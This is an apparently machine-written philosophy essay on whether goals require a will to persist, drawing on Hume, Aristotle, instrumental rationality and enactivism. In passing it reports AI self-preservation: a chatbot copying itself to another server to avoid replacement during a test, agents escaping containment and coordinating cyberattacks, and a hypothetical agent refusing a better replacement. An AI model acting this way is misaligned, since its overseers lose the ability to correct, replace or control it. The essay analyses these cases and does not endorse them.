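# Can a purely rational agent without a will to persist have goals?

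## The claim that goals presuppose a will to persist

Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and commentators think that nothing can have a goal unless it also has a will to go on existing. If they are right, a purely rational agent without such a will would either want nothing or not care whether it got what it was after, and in either case it would have no interest in power. The question belongs to the philosophy of action and rationality, and it has come up most recently in a dispute about artificial intelligence.

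The dispute appeared in April 2026 in Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*. The Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton was asked whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, has a survival instinct. He answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Nobody needs to give it survival as a goal, he said, since "it will derive this goal."

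Ezequiel Di Paolo is a cognitive scientist and a main contributor to the enactive approach, which grounds mind and purpose in the self-maintenance of living things. Di Paolo told the essay's author that for an AI to care about its survival, it would need a body whose parts depend on each other and on the outside world and could fail at any time. Di Paolo's example was a robot that loses any skill it stops practising and risks overheating whenever it practises. Such a robot might ask to put off a job until the next day. A system that cared in this way "would not care about completing your goals first and existing second." The essay's author concluded that Hinton's argument fails on the enactive view, because self-preservation has to be the core goal rather than a subgoal.

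Hinton was describing what an agent with goals would conclude, while Di Paolo was describing what it takes to care. Their answers contradict each other only if having a goal involves caring about something, and the argument for a will to persist starts from that assumption.

### The argument step by step

Proponents seldom write the argument out in full, but schopenhauer1 (2018), a pseudonymous contributor to an online philosophy forum, gives a plain version in *Artificial Intelligence, Will, and Existence*. The contributor imagines an AI that has improved itself as far as it can. It would lack the biological habit of striving, and without striving, on this view, intelligence has nothing to do. The AI would therefore see no point in maintaining itself and would eventually shut itself down. The contributor compares it with Arthur Schopenhauer's picture of human beings as creatures who strive,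 reach what they wanted and strive again, for no final reason.

With the missing steps filled in, the argument has three premises:

1. To have a goal is to care how things turn out.
2. Caring how things turn out requires a stake in one's own continued existence.
3. Reason alone supplies no wish to continue existing.

The strong version of the claim is about a purely rational agent, which by stipulation reasons flawlessly and has no drives, feelings or inclinations beyond what reason supplies. If reason supplies no wish to continue existing, the agent has none. It then has no stake in its own existence, so it does not care how things turn out, and so it has no goals.

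In a weak version of the claim, the agent still has goals but is indifferent to whether they come about, meaning that it ranks the outcomes equally. People often conflate the two versions, but they cannot share all three premises. If having a goal is caring how things turn out, an agent cannot have goals and be indifferent to the results. A defender of the weak version therefore has to drop premise 1 and give a less demanding account of what a goal is.

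Both versions are supposed to show that the agent has no interest in power. This requires a further assumption, usually unstated, that no one who is indifferent to everything power could bring about seeks power.

There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3, because one is about a stake and the other is about a wish. A man asleep in a burning house has a stake in whether the smoke alarm works, although he isn't wishing for anything. A stake can be a fact about one's situation, such as the fact that a living body can fail and die, whereas a wish is a state of mind. The argument works only if the stake that caring requires is itself a wish or cannot exist without one.

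The forum contributors who answered schopenhauer1 disagreed about whether an AI needs a will. Akanthinos replied that programmers can supply goals and motivation entirely in code, so an AI needs no will to have them. Relativist thought it was a mistake to separate intelligence from will, because deliberation is always directed at some goal. On that view, an intelligent agent without a will could not exist, even as a listless machine. Schopenhauer1 answered Akanthinos that an AI this advanced would have moved far beyond its programmers' intentions, which shifts the question from where its goals first came from to what would sustain them.

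### Three things called a will to persist

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 pleads "I'm afraid, Dave" while an astronaut removes its memory modules. HAL's fear, if it is real, belongs to a felt drive to stay alive, which comes with dread of ending. Hinton seemed to have something like this in mind in a July 2025 lecture at the Royal Institution, quoted in Quanta Magazine. After describing a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers meant to replace it, he said, "They want to survive like we do." Transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research, discussed in the same essay, show that the testers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then let it discover that its replacement would not pursue that goal. Copying itself was a way of carrying out the instruction. That fits Hinton's later answer about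 derived subgoals much better than his remark about wanting to survive as people do.

An agent might also prefer to exist as an end rather than a means, without feeling anything about it. Philosophers would call this a terminal preference. All else being equal, the agent would choose the outcome in which it continues to exist.

The remaining possibility is that an agent's reason to survive derives from its goals. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." *Against Coercion* (2026) states the same idea more technically, saying that an artificial system with long-term goals has to track its own "operational continuity" because it cannot fulfil those goals otherwise. The paper describes the result as a functional analogue of self-preservation. The system behaves in some respects like a creature that wants to live, but it does so in order to achieve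 something else.

A small change to the coffee case separates a derived reason to survive from a terminal preference for existing. Suppose the coffee is certain to arrive without the agent's help. An agent that wanted to survive only so that the coffee would arrive no longer has a reason to survive, while an agent with a terminal preference for existing still does.

In this argument, the will to persist must be the felt drive or the terminal preference, because it cannot come from wanting something else. If derived reasons counted, the argument would be circular, because an agent would already need goals to have the will to persist that goals are said to require.

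Bacteria don't fit neatly anywhere on this list. A bacterium keeps itself going, and not for the sake of some further project, but we need not suppose that it dreads its end or compares futures with and without itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, following the philosopher Kim Sterelny, distinguishes desires from drives. A desire is usually understood to represent what it is a desire for, while a drive can be a more basic mechanism that represents nothing. The bacterium seems to have a drive without the feeling, and the enactive case relies on drives of this kind.

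### Four things called a goal

The word "goal" is even less settled. In its widest sense, it covers any state of affairs that an agent is set to bring about or prefers to the alternatives. This sense includes at least four narrower ones, and a thermostat, a chess program, a bacterium and a person illustrate the differences between them.

The least demanding idea of a goal is a state towards which a mechanism tends. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) counted behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, however orderly, is not directed to any particular final condition. They thought purposeful behaviour generally requires negative feedback,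 in which the remaining distance from the goal corrects what the object does next. A thermostat fits this description well, since it measures the difference between the room's temperature and the setting on the dial and runs the heating until the difference is gone. The account does not require the object to care about its goal, and they meant it to apply to machines and organisms alike.

A chess program calculates positions that do not yet exist and chooses the move that scores best by its measure of winning. Checkmate is a represented end for the program, because it plays a part in the calculations before it happens on the board. In the standard theory of action, an agent acts intentionally when states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause its movements in the right way. Whether a chess program has such states is disputed. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has them if attributing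 them helps to predict what it will do, as it plainly does here. Realists think good predictions are not enough and that the system must contain internal states that really have the right content.

Having a desire takes more than having a goal, but how much more depends on the theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On a generous reading, this could include the chess program. Galen Strawson's theory ties desire to pleasure and displeasure instead, so a creature unable to act at all could still have desires if it could be pleased or displeased. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with a kind of learning from reward, which in principle requires neither movement nor feeling. Anyone who says that a purely rational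 agent has no desires should therefore say whether it lacks the disposition to act, the capacity for pleasure and displeasure, or this kind of learning.

Lastly, a goal may be something the agent feels matters. The same entry summarises Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring about a person, which combines being moved to act for that person's good with a pattern of attention and emotion, such as fear when things look bad for them and relief when things turn out well. A mother waiting for her child's test results has nothing left to do, but the outcome still matters to her. The chess program has plenty to do, but as far as anyone can tell, the result does not matter to it.

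That leaves the bacterium, which swims towards food and away from poison. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, argue that it has goals in a sense that a thermostat does not, because its own organisation sets a standard that its behaviour can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to keep itself alive, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The paper quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas on metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining system to keep up or restore the conditions it needs, and distinguishes it from both a target that a designer assigns and conscious intention. Enactive writers also say that things *matter* to such a system. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), something matters to an agent if it supports or threatens the agent's self-maintenance.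 Something can matter in this sense without the agent feeling what the waiting mother feels.

| | State it tends towards | Represented end | Desire | Felt to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The set temperature | No | No, on most theories | No |
| Chess program | A won game | Yes, unless one demands more than useful prediction and calculation | Depends on the theory | No sign of it |
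| Bacterium | Conditions in which it can live | Probably not | A drive, more plausibly | Things bear on its survival; feeling is doubtful |
| Person | Yes, as in keeping a steady body temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where the argument can change its subject

Premise 1, that having a goal means caring how things turn out, is hard to deny if a goal is something felt to matter, because it is then close to a definition. But the conclusion then means only that a purely rational agent has no feelings about outcomes, which was already stipulated. A chess program has no such feelings either, and it still wins games. If a goal is only a state towards which something tends, the conclusion is remarkable, since it means that the agent would not tend towards any state. But premise 1 then implies that a thermostat cares about the temperature. The argument is most persuasive when a reader accepts the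 premise in the first sense of "goal" and the conclusion in the second.

Maarten Boudry makes a related complaint about people who fear AI. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, he observes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate, because its goal of winning is limited to a single game or even a single move. In *What Does AI Want?*, he blames the use of one word for both the persistent drives of evolved creatures, which come with an impulse to self-preservation, and the narrow targets that people program into machines. He thinks those who expect AI to seek dominance mistake programmed goals for evolved ones.

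People can make the same mistake in reverse by inferring that a system without evolved drives has no goals worth worrying about. In April 2026, a Quanta writer said that current AI systems showed no evidence of having developed goals of their own. By September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was writing in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* about AI agents that had escaped their containment and coordinated on cyberattacks, working "toward goals nobody had specified." If a goal is an end that guides behaviour, those incidents make the April claim outdated. They are not evidence that anything mattered to the agents in the way a test result matters to a waiting parent.

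"Survival" is similarly ambiguous between a condition for having goals and a goal in itself. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, argues that self-perpetuation must be the final goal of living things and of any competent AI, because anything that stops existing can't pursue other goals. This reason is true, though Freestone admits it is close to a tautology, but it doesn't show that survival is the final goal. Someone writing a letter has to keep breathing to finish it, but breathing is not the purpose of the letter. Premise 2 can seem plausible through the same confusion, if the claim that an agent must exist to pursue something is mistaken for the claim that it must have a stake in existing to care about anything.

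Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* says a neuroscientist would find it puzzling that anyone expects a sentient AI to want to take over the world. That reaction is fair if wanting power means having an appetite for dominance, which an agent without a will to persist might be expected to lack. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton fears AI systems may derive harmful subgoals. This worry does not involve an appetite for dominance. Hinton says "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," where "concern" can mean that the outcome matters to the system, or only that its behaviour stays directed at the goal.

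## Terminal values and instrumental rationality

The harmful subgoals that worry Hinton would be things a system wants only because they help it get something else. Philosophers say that such things have instrumental value for the system. A terminal value, also called a final end or an intrinsic desire, is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys, because the keys open the car and the car can get them to a supermarket that sells chocolate. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person no longer has this reason to want the keys, the car or the drive, but may want chocolate as much as before.

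The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as taking suitable means to one's ends. It is a standard for how well an agent pursues its ends, whatever they are. Immanuel Kant's examples were a doctor who intends to cure a patient and a poisoner who intends to kill a victim. If either refuses to take a step the plan needs, the fault is the same, and the standard does not favour the doctor's end over the poisoner's.

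### An agent that wants only restored paintings

Suppose an agent values restored paintings and nothing else, and only one damaged painting is left in the world. The agent assigns 100 points to its being restored and 0 to its staying damaged. It has the €5,000 that a conservator charges. The conservator succeeds 80% of the time, and nobody will attempt the work unless the agent pays. The agent can therefore expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 points if it has the money and 0 if it doesn't. This makes the money worth 80 points to the agent, even though it values money only as a means to restoring the painting.

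In general, the money is worth the difference it makes to the chance of a restoration, multiplied by the value of the restoration:

worth of the money = (chance with the money − chance without it) × 100

| Situation | Chance with the money | Chance without it | Worth of the money | Worth of a restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent will pay | 80% | 0% | 80 | 100 |
| The conservator's eyesight is failing | 40% | 0% | 40 | 100 |
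| A foundation will probably pay if the agent cannot | 80% | 60% | 20 | 100 |
| The foundation will certainly pay if the agent cannot | 80% | 80% | 0 | 100 |
| The foundation has a better conservator but helps only the penniless | 80% | 95% | −15 | 100 |
| A fire has destroyed the canvas | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |

The value of the money ranges from 80 to −15, while the last column stays the same. When the foundation is certain to step in, the agent's money could still pay for the restoration, but it is worth nothing because the painting has the same chance without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a doctor who is sure to relieve a patient's pain with one drug, and so has no reason to add a second that would help produce the relief without improving it. When the foundation helps only the penniless, the agent does best to give its money away, which an onlooker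 might mistake for a loss of interest in the painting.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a general decision system with a list of outcomes, a list of actions, the probabilities that connect them, and a function that gives each outcome a utility. Terminal and instrumental values are separate types in this system, like integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts between them. Only the utility function records what the agent wants for its own sake. The agent calculates the value of everything else from the probabilities and recalculates it when they change.

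### When failing to take the means is irrational

The painting agent always does what its calculations favour. People often don't, and not every failure to pursue something one wants is irrational. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. One of these desires will go unsatisfied, and there is nothing wrong with that. It would be irrational, though, to decide on the paper and then do nothing towards writing it. For this reason many philosophers now state the basic requirement in terms of intentions rather than desires. An agent is means-end incoherent if, at one and the same time:

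1. it intends to do E;
2. it believes that it will do E only if it intends to do M; and
3. it does not intend to do M.

The second condition requires an agent to intend a means only if achieving the end depends on intending it now. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a plane would get them there can coherently decline to fly, because a ship would do as well. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that this will hurt must intend to use the instruments, but need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not the dentist intends the pain. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, and can trust that the intention will come when the thesis is done.

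John Broome illustrates instrumental irrationality with a man in a burning hotel. The man intends to live, and he knows he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. But he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has the facts right, but his intentions and beliefs don't fit together.

Philosophers disagree about how to state the requirement that he violates. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this will happen only if the ruler intends to kill a rival, but the ruler has no such intention. The two main readings differ in how much falls within the scope of "rationality requires":

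- Narrow scope: if you intend the end and believe that intending the means is necessary, then rationality requires that you intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend the end and believe that intending the means is necessary, you intend the means.

On the narrow reading, the ruler's state of mind meets the condition, so rationality requires the ruler to intend the murder. On the wide reading, rationality rules out only the combination of intending to stay in power, believing the murder is necessary for that, and not intending the murder. The ruler can restore coherence by intending the murder, giving up the intention to stay in power, or revising the belief that the murder is necessary.

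Advocates of wide scope say that the narrow reading allows bootstrapping, in which people create obligations merely by having certain intentions and beliefs. If we ought to do what rationality requires, then a student who intends to pass an exam and believes that only cheating will do it ought to cheat. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that the wide reading treats taking the means, giving up the end, and revising the belief that the means is necessary as equally good responses. Revising that belief merely because one dislikes the means looks like wishful thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, giving up the end can seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

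The wide requirement faces a further difficulty if the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either the intention or the belief, because intending the murder is then the only way to comply. If we ought to comply, and ought to take any necessary means to what we ought to do, the ruler ought to intend the murder after all. Some philosophers reject the principle about necessary means. Michael Bratman answers that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and no longer applies when someone can no longer revise an end.

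On both the narrow and the wide reading, a purely rational agent that intends nothing is never means-end incoherent. It never meets the condition in the narrow requirement, and it never has the combination that the wide requirement rules out. Similarly, if the man on the windowsill had no intention of living, his singing would be strange and sad, but he would not be means-end incoherent. Means-end coherence therefore neither produces a wish to survive nor requires one. This supports the premise that reason supplies no wish to continue existing, at least for instrumental reason.

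An analogue of a puzzle by Lewis Carroll suggests that it would not help to give the agent instrumental rationality as its only end. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles gets the Tortoise to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, but the Tortoise still won't draw it. Similarly, someone who ignores the means to their ends would also ignore the means to an additional end of doing what instrumental rationality requires. Peter Railton infers that a commitment to instrumental rationality cannot be just another end. It seems better to think of it as a capacity that an agent exercises in pursuing the ends it has, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can still ask why anyone should exercise it.

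### Why not everything can be a means

Aristotle argued in *Nicomachean Ethics* that an agent must want at least one thing for its own sake. For example, bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. If the agent wanted each thing only as a means to another, the chain would never end, and its desire would be "empty and vain."

Scholars disagree about what Aristotle means by this emptiness. On an interpretation that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, he is proving that nobody could act or desire at all without a final end. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* defends a weaker reading, on which it is better for rational agents to organise their lives around a final end, and those who don't are reasoning badly about what to do. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, thinks Aristotle's claim appears false as it stands but is plausible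 as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. If Coren is right, we can learn little from it about a purely rational agent, which has no ordinary human psychology.

The painting example is a version of the argument that does not depend on psychology. The money had value only because a restoration was worth 100 points. If a restoration were worth 0 points, the money would be worth nothing, whatever the probabilities.

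A circular chain does not help either. Suppose an agent wants money only to buy paint, and wants paint only to sell it for money. If each is certain to lead to the other, both could be worth 10 points or both 1,000, and the circle does not determine which. If each leads to the other only 90% of the time, the money must be worth 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of its own value, which is possible only if that value is zero.

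Aristotle goes on to speak of *the* chief good, and critics have accused him of a fallacy. Every chain of purposes may end somewhere without all of them ending in the same place, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* replies that the argument leaves room for several branching trees of purposes, each with its own highest end. Aristotle allows a little later that there may be more than one final end. Whether there is one or several doesn't affect the question about the will to persist. The regress argument shows that an agent that wants anything must want something for its own sake, but not that every agent wants something. It also gives no reason to expect the chains to end at survival rather than at something else, such as paintings.

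The same is true of reasons as of wants. Some philosophers replace the requirement on intentions with a principle that passes reasons from ends to means: if you ought to do E, and M is necessary for E, you ought to do M. This principle avoids bootstrapping because it covers only ends you ought to pursue. But as Way explains, it cannot be the only principle of practical rationality, because it gives you a reason for the means only if you already have a reason for the end. On its own, it would leave us with no reasons to do anything.

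The common claim that all practical rationality is instrumental can therefore mean two things. It may mean that being rational is only a matter of coherence, in which case the wide-scope requirement could be part of a complete account of rationality, since it needs no reasons for ends. Or it may express a desire-based theory of reasons, on which wanting something for its own sake gives one a reason to pursue it, and so a reason to take the means to it. Neither view gives an agent without desires a first end. Such an agent could have ends only if reason can set them in some other way, which David Hume denied and Kantians affirm.

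### Misers, runners and avengers

The line between terminal and instrumental value can look blurred in practice, and the miser is the standard example. Mill observes in *Utilitarianism* that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles." People want it for what it buys, and by association some come to want it for itself. A miser would still value money if there were nothing left to spend it on, so it has terminal value for the miser and the distinction still applies.

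It is less clear whether the miser wants the coins or the pleasure of having them. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore complains that Mill contradicts himself by admitting that people desire money in itself while arguing that they desire only pleasure. Mill's explanation was that the money has become part of the miser's happiness. Suppose a thief replaces the coins with perfect fakes and the miser never finds out. The miser has lost what they wanted if they wanted the coins themselves, but not if they wanted only the pleasure.

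Mill's story also shows that the origin of a want doesn't determine whether it is instrumental or terminal. Someone might take up running on a doctor's advice, learn ten years later that it does their health no good, and carry on anyway. Running began as a means and has become an end. Similarly, natural selection may have favoured parental love because it helped genes to spread, but parents don't love their children in order to spread their genes. An end can therefore exist because it aided survival without being pursued for the sake of survival. But Mill's mechanism was association, a habit of human minds. A purely rational agent would lack that habit, so it would not acquire terminal values as the miser did.

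Many things have both terminal and instrumental value. Aristotle says we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for the sake of happiness, but would still choose them if nothing came of them. The two kinds of value can add up. A violinist might give playing in an orchestra 30 points for itself and another 50 for the friends it is likely to bring. If the friends move away, the violinist still values playing at 30 points.

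An agent can value something for its own sake even if that thing's value depends on something else. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) separates the distinction between final and instrumental goods, which is about whether we value a thing as an end or as a means, from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goods, which is about whether its goodness is unconditional or depends on some condition. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes an argument that some things have final value without having intrinsic value, meaning value that depends only on their internal properties. For example, a widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake but not care for an exact copy, because the copy was never on her hand at the wedding. The ring's value depends on its history, but the ring is not a means to that history. Similarly, an agent may have to exist in order to value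 anything, but it need not value things as means to existing.

Max Weber's types of action also complicate the distinction. He called action instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when someone uses expectations about things and other people as means to calculated ends. Action is value-rational (*wertrational*) when it comes from a conscious belief that some form of behaviour is valuable for its own sake, "independently of its prospects of success." Weber had in mind people who do what duty, honour or religion seems to them to require, whatever the consequences for themselves.

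Such a person is hard to fit into the painting table, which assigns points to everything. Jon Elster, in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), suggests that a value-rational agent gives one value absolute priority. The agent compares its options by that value first and considers anything else only to break a tie. On this model, someone who will not lie would not tell one lie, however many paintings it would restore. The end is the state of affairs in which the agent acts in that way. The action makes up this end rather than causing it, just as playing each bar makes up the playing of a sonata.

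Elster also shows that instrumental rationality and value rationality can occur in one action. If a man insults my sister while I am away, and I regard revenge as an unconditional duty, I may need great ingenuity to track him down. The hunt is instrumentally rational and the revenge is value-rational, since I want it for no further purpose. Value-rational agents therefore have goals and can be good at choosing means. They show that an agent can be wholly committed to something without considering whether it will survive.

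### Survival on either side of the line

Staying alive can have instrumental value, terminal value or both. It usually counts as a means even when it causes nothing directly, because philosophers also count anything that fulfils a precondition for an end as a means. Registering for a conference, for example, is a means of attending it.

Suppose the painting agent values the restoration at 100 points and has no money but can supervise the conservator. The restoration has an 80% chance of success if the agent is there and a 20% chance if it is not. The agent's continued existence is then worth 60 points to it, entirely because of the painting. Once the painting is restored and secure in a museum, and there are no others left to restore, the agent's existence is worth nothing to it. A second agent also values the restoration at 100 points, but it values its own existence in itself at 10 points,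 so existing is worth 70 points to it before the restoration and 10 afterwards.

During the work, the two will usually behave alike, and both will resist anyone who tries to switch them off for no reason. They will differ if someone offers to replace them with a better supervisor, who would raise the chance of success from 80% to 85%. The first agent accepts because 85 points is more than 80. The second refuses because it adds 10 points for continuing to exist, which makes staying worth 90.

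## Hume's argument that reason sets no ends

The second agent refuses the better supervisor because it gives its own existence 10 points. No calculation in the example produced those points, or the 100 points for a restored painting. If an agent could reason its way to such values, it might also reason its way to a wish to go on existing. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason cannot produce such values.

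Hume argued that reason alone can never move the will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He was attacking an old view that reason and passion compete to govern us and that a good person makes sure reason wins. In *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Mattey traces this view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

Hume uses "passion" for more than strong emotion. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he counts desire and aversion, grief and joy, and hope and fear among the passions that arise directly from pain or pleasure. By "the will" he means only something we feel when we knowingly start a movement or a thought. He would therefore call what this discussion calls a will to persist a passion.

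### What reasoning can find out

Hume says the understanding works in two ways. It can trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or learn from experience how objects are related, above all as causes and effects. He thinks hardly anyone will say that mathematics by itself moves us to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. The arithmetic affects what he does only because he learns from it what his money will do.

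Causal reasoning seems more likely to move us, since it is about the world we act in, but on Hume's account the impulse to act "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it." Suppose someone dreads toothache and works out that seeing a dentist now will prevent it. Their dread then makes them want to see the dentist. If they had concluded that cloves would work better, they would have wanted cloves. The reasoning affects which remedy they want, but if they had not minded toothache or anything else the dentist could affect, they would have learned the same fact about dentistry without wanting to go.

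Hume's second conclusion is that reason cannot oppose a passion. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and if reason cannot produce an impulse by itself, it cannot produce an opposing one either. On this view, when we say that a man's reason overcame his anger, another passion must have restrained him, perhaps concern for his reputation. Hume then writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." This is a conclusion about where impulses come from, though out of context it sounds like advice to follow one's feelings. The "ought" is harder to explain, since nobody needs to recommend the only possible arrangement.

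The argument is valid, but its first premise assumes a good deal. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls that premise question-begging. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning, which ends in an intention rather than a belief, will say that Hume has left out this third kind of reasoning.

Hume did think that beliefs can affect the passions. The philosopher Constantine Sandis quotes an earlier passage of the *Treatise*, which says that believing in an object gives the idea of it much the same influence on the passions as perceiving it. Believing that there is a bull in the field can frighten a walker almost as much as seeing it. But the walker already minds being gored, and an agent that minded nothing could learn about the bull without becoming afraid.

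### Passions cannot be true or false

Hume's second argument starts from the claim that a passion is an "original existence," meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. When I am angry, he says, my anger no more refers to some other object than my being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Truth and falsehood depend on whether an idea agrees with the thing it copies. A passion copies nothing, so it cannot be false, and therefore it cannot conflict with reason, which deals only in truth and falsehood.

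Hume's claim that anger represents nothing is strange, since anger is usually anger at someone. Millgram thinks Hume had to make it because of his theory of mental content. Hume took ideas to be something like pictures, which get their content by resembling what they copy, so any change to the picture changes what it is a picture of. Writing "belief" across the sky in a mental picture of a landscape would only produce a picture of a landscape with writing in its sky. Only vividness is left to distinguish believing in a golden mountain from merely imagining one. But vividness cannot also distinguish desires from beliefs. More evidence for the golden mountain makes the belief more vivid without turning it into a wish for gold, and a wish does not become a belief as it fades. Hume could therefore keep desires separate from beliefs only by denying that desires are pictures.

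Hardly anyone now accepts this theory of content, and Millgram concludes that philosophers today cannot simply borrow the arguments that rest on it. But a more modest claim may be enough. Even if desires represent things, they don't represent them as being so, and so evidence about how things are cannot refute a desire in the way it refutes a belief. If a farmer believes it will rain tomorrow and the day stays dry, the belief is false. The farmer's wish for rain is also about rain, but a dry day makes it unfulfilled, not false. A desire might still be mistaken in some other way, for instance by being for something that isn't worth having.

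Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. In the first, it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone is afraid of a burglar who isn't there. In the second, a person acting on a passion chooses means that will not work. Strictly speaking, he says, the mistake in both cases lies in the judgement and not in the passion. Hume's own example is a man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and who stops wanting it when he is convinced that he is wrong about the taste.

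Hume argues that a preference can be contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose useless means. His most notorious examples follow from this. It is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good for oneself. People tend to remember the first example, which suggests monstrous selfishness, and forget the second, which is an equally extreme case of generosity. Hume doesn't recommend either preference. Such preferences might be cruel, foolish or mad, but they would not involve believing anything false. By the same argument, reason doesn't support the ordinary preference for saving the world either.

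The example of the stranger is the most relevant to the will to persist. If someone can choose total ruin without making a mistake in reasoning, then an agent can reason flawlessly without wanting to preserve itself. This is premise 3 of the argument, that reason alone doesn't give an agent a wish to continue existing.

### Where the questions stop

Hume argued for the same conclusion twelve years after the *Treatise* began to appear, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man will answer that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If you then ask him why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. He might also have said that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to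 ask why he wants pleasure. The series of reasons cannot go on forever, so "Something must be desirable on its own account."

Hume adds to Aristotle's regress an explanation of why we want the final end. He says we want it because it agrees immediately with human sentiment and affection, and that the intellect has no part in this. It follows, he says, that if we were totally indifferent to an end, we would be equally indifferent to the means to it.

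Neither of the man's chains of reasons ends at staying alive. He wants health because sickness hurts, or because he has a job to do, and he never says he wants it in order to go on existing. Hume also recognizes ends other than pleasure and the avoidance of pain. In the same appendix, he describes virtue as an end desirable on its own account, "without fee and reward." In the *Treatise*, he says a man may want someone who injured him to be punished, whether or not he gains any pleasure or advantage from it.

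The regress shows that the questions must stop, but it doesn't show that they stop at a sentiment. Someone who reaches "because it hurts" could hold that pain is bad and that we know this by reason, much as we know that two and three make five. Hume has other arguments against that reply. He says we must already know all the relevant facts when we judge a crime, so reason has no further fact to discover, and the blame we then feel must come from something other than reason. He also argues that if crime were only a matter of relations between things, a young tree that grows over its parent and destroys it would be as guilty as Nero, who had his mother killed.

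The tree is not a very good example, because Nero knew what he was doing and the tree did not, and a rationalist can count that difference among the facts. Hume's comparison with geometry is better. Euclid explained all the properties of the circle without mentioning its beauty, and someone could learn them all without finding circles beautiful. In the same way, it seems, someone could learn every fact about pain or death and still not mind either. Hume's opponents would say that this person has failed to see that these facts give reasons. Hume is right that the person has missed none of the ordinary facts, but the dispute is over whether there are further facts about reasons.

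### Love of life on a list of passions

In Hume's view, reason is powerless, but people often feel that it governs them because they mistake calm passions for it. These passions cause so little disturbance that we know them better by their effects than by any feeling, and reasoning is also calm. He divides them into a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, and certain instincts "originally implanted in our natures," such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life, and kindness to children.

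This gives Hume a good explanation of why survival can look like something reason demands. A man who calmly looks both ways before crossing the road might say he is just being sensible. According to Hume, he has good information about traffic and a calm love of life. Without the love of life, the same information would not make him wait, unless he had some other reason to reach the far side. So wanting to live for its own sake is a passion, and premise 3 has Hume's explicit support.

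The same list does not support premise 2, that caring about anything requires a stake in one's own existence. Hume names benevolence, love of life and kindness to children side by side as original instincts, without deriving the other two from love of life. A father who runs back into a burning house for his daughter acts on one of these instincts against another, and nothing in Hume's account implies that his kindness depends on his wish to live. Hume insists that people often act knowingly against their own interest.

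Hume's list doesn't prove that the instincts on it could exist separately. He was describing human beings, who normally have all of them, and he doesn't ask what a creature must be like to have any passion at all. Someone who thinks that only living things can care about anything could accept the whole list and argue that every item depends on having a body that can die. They would need a separate argument for this, which Hume doesn't provide.

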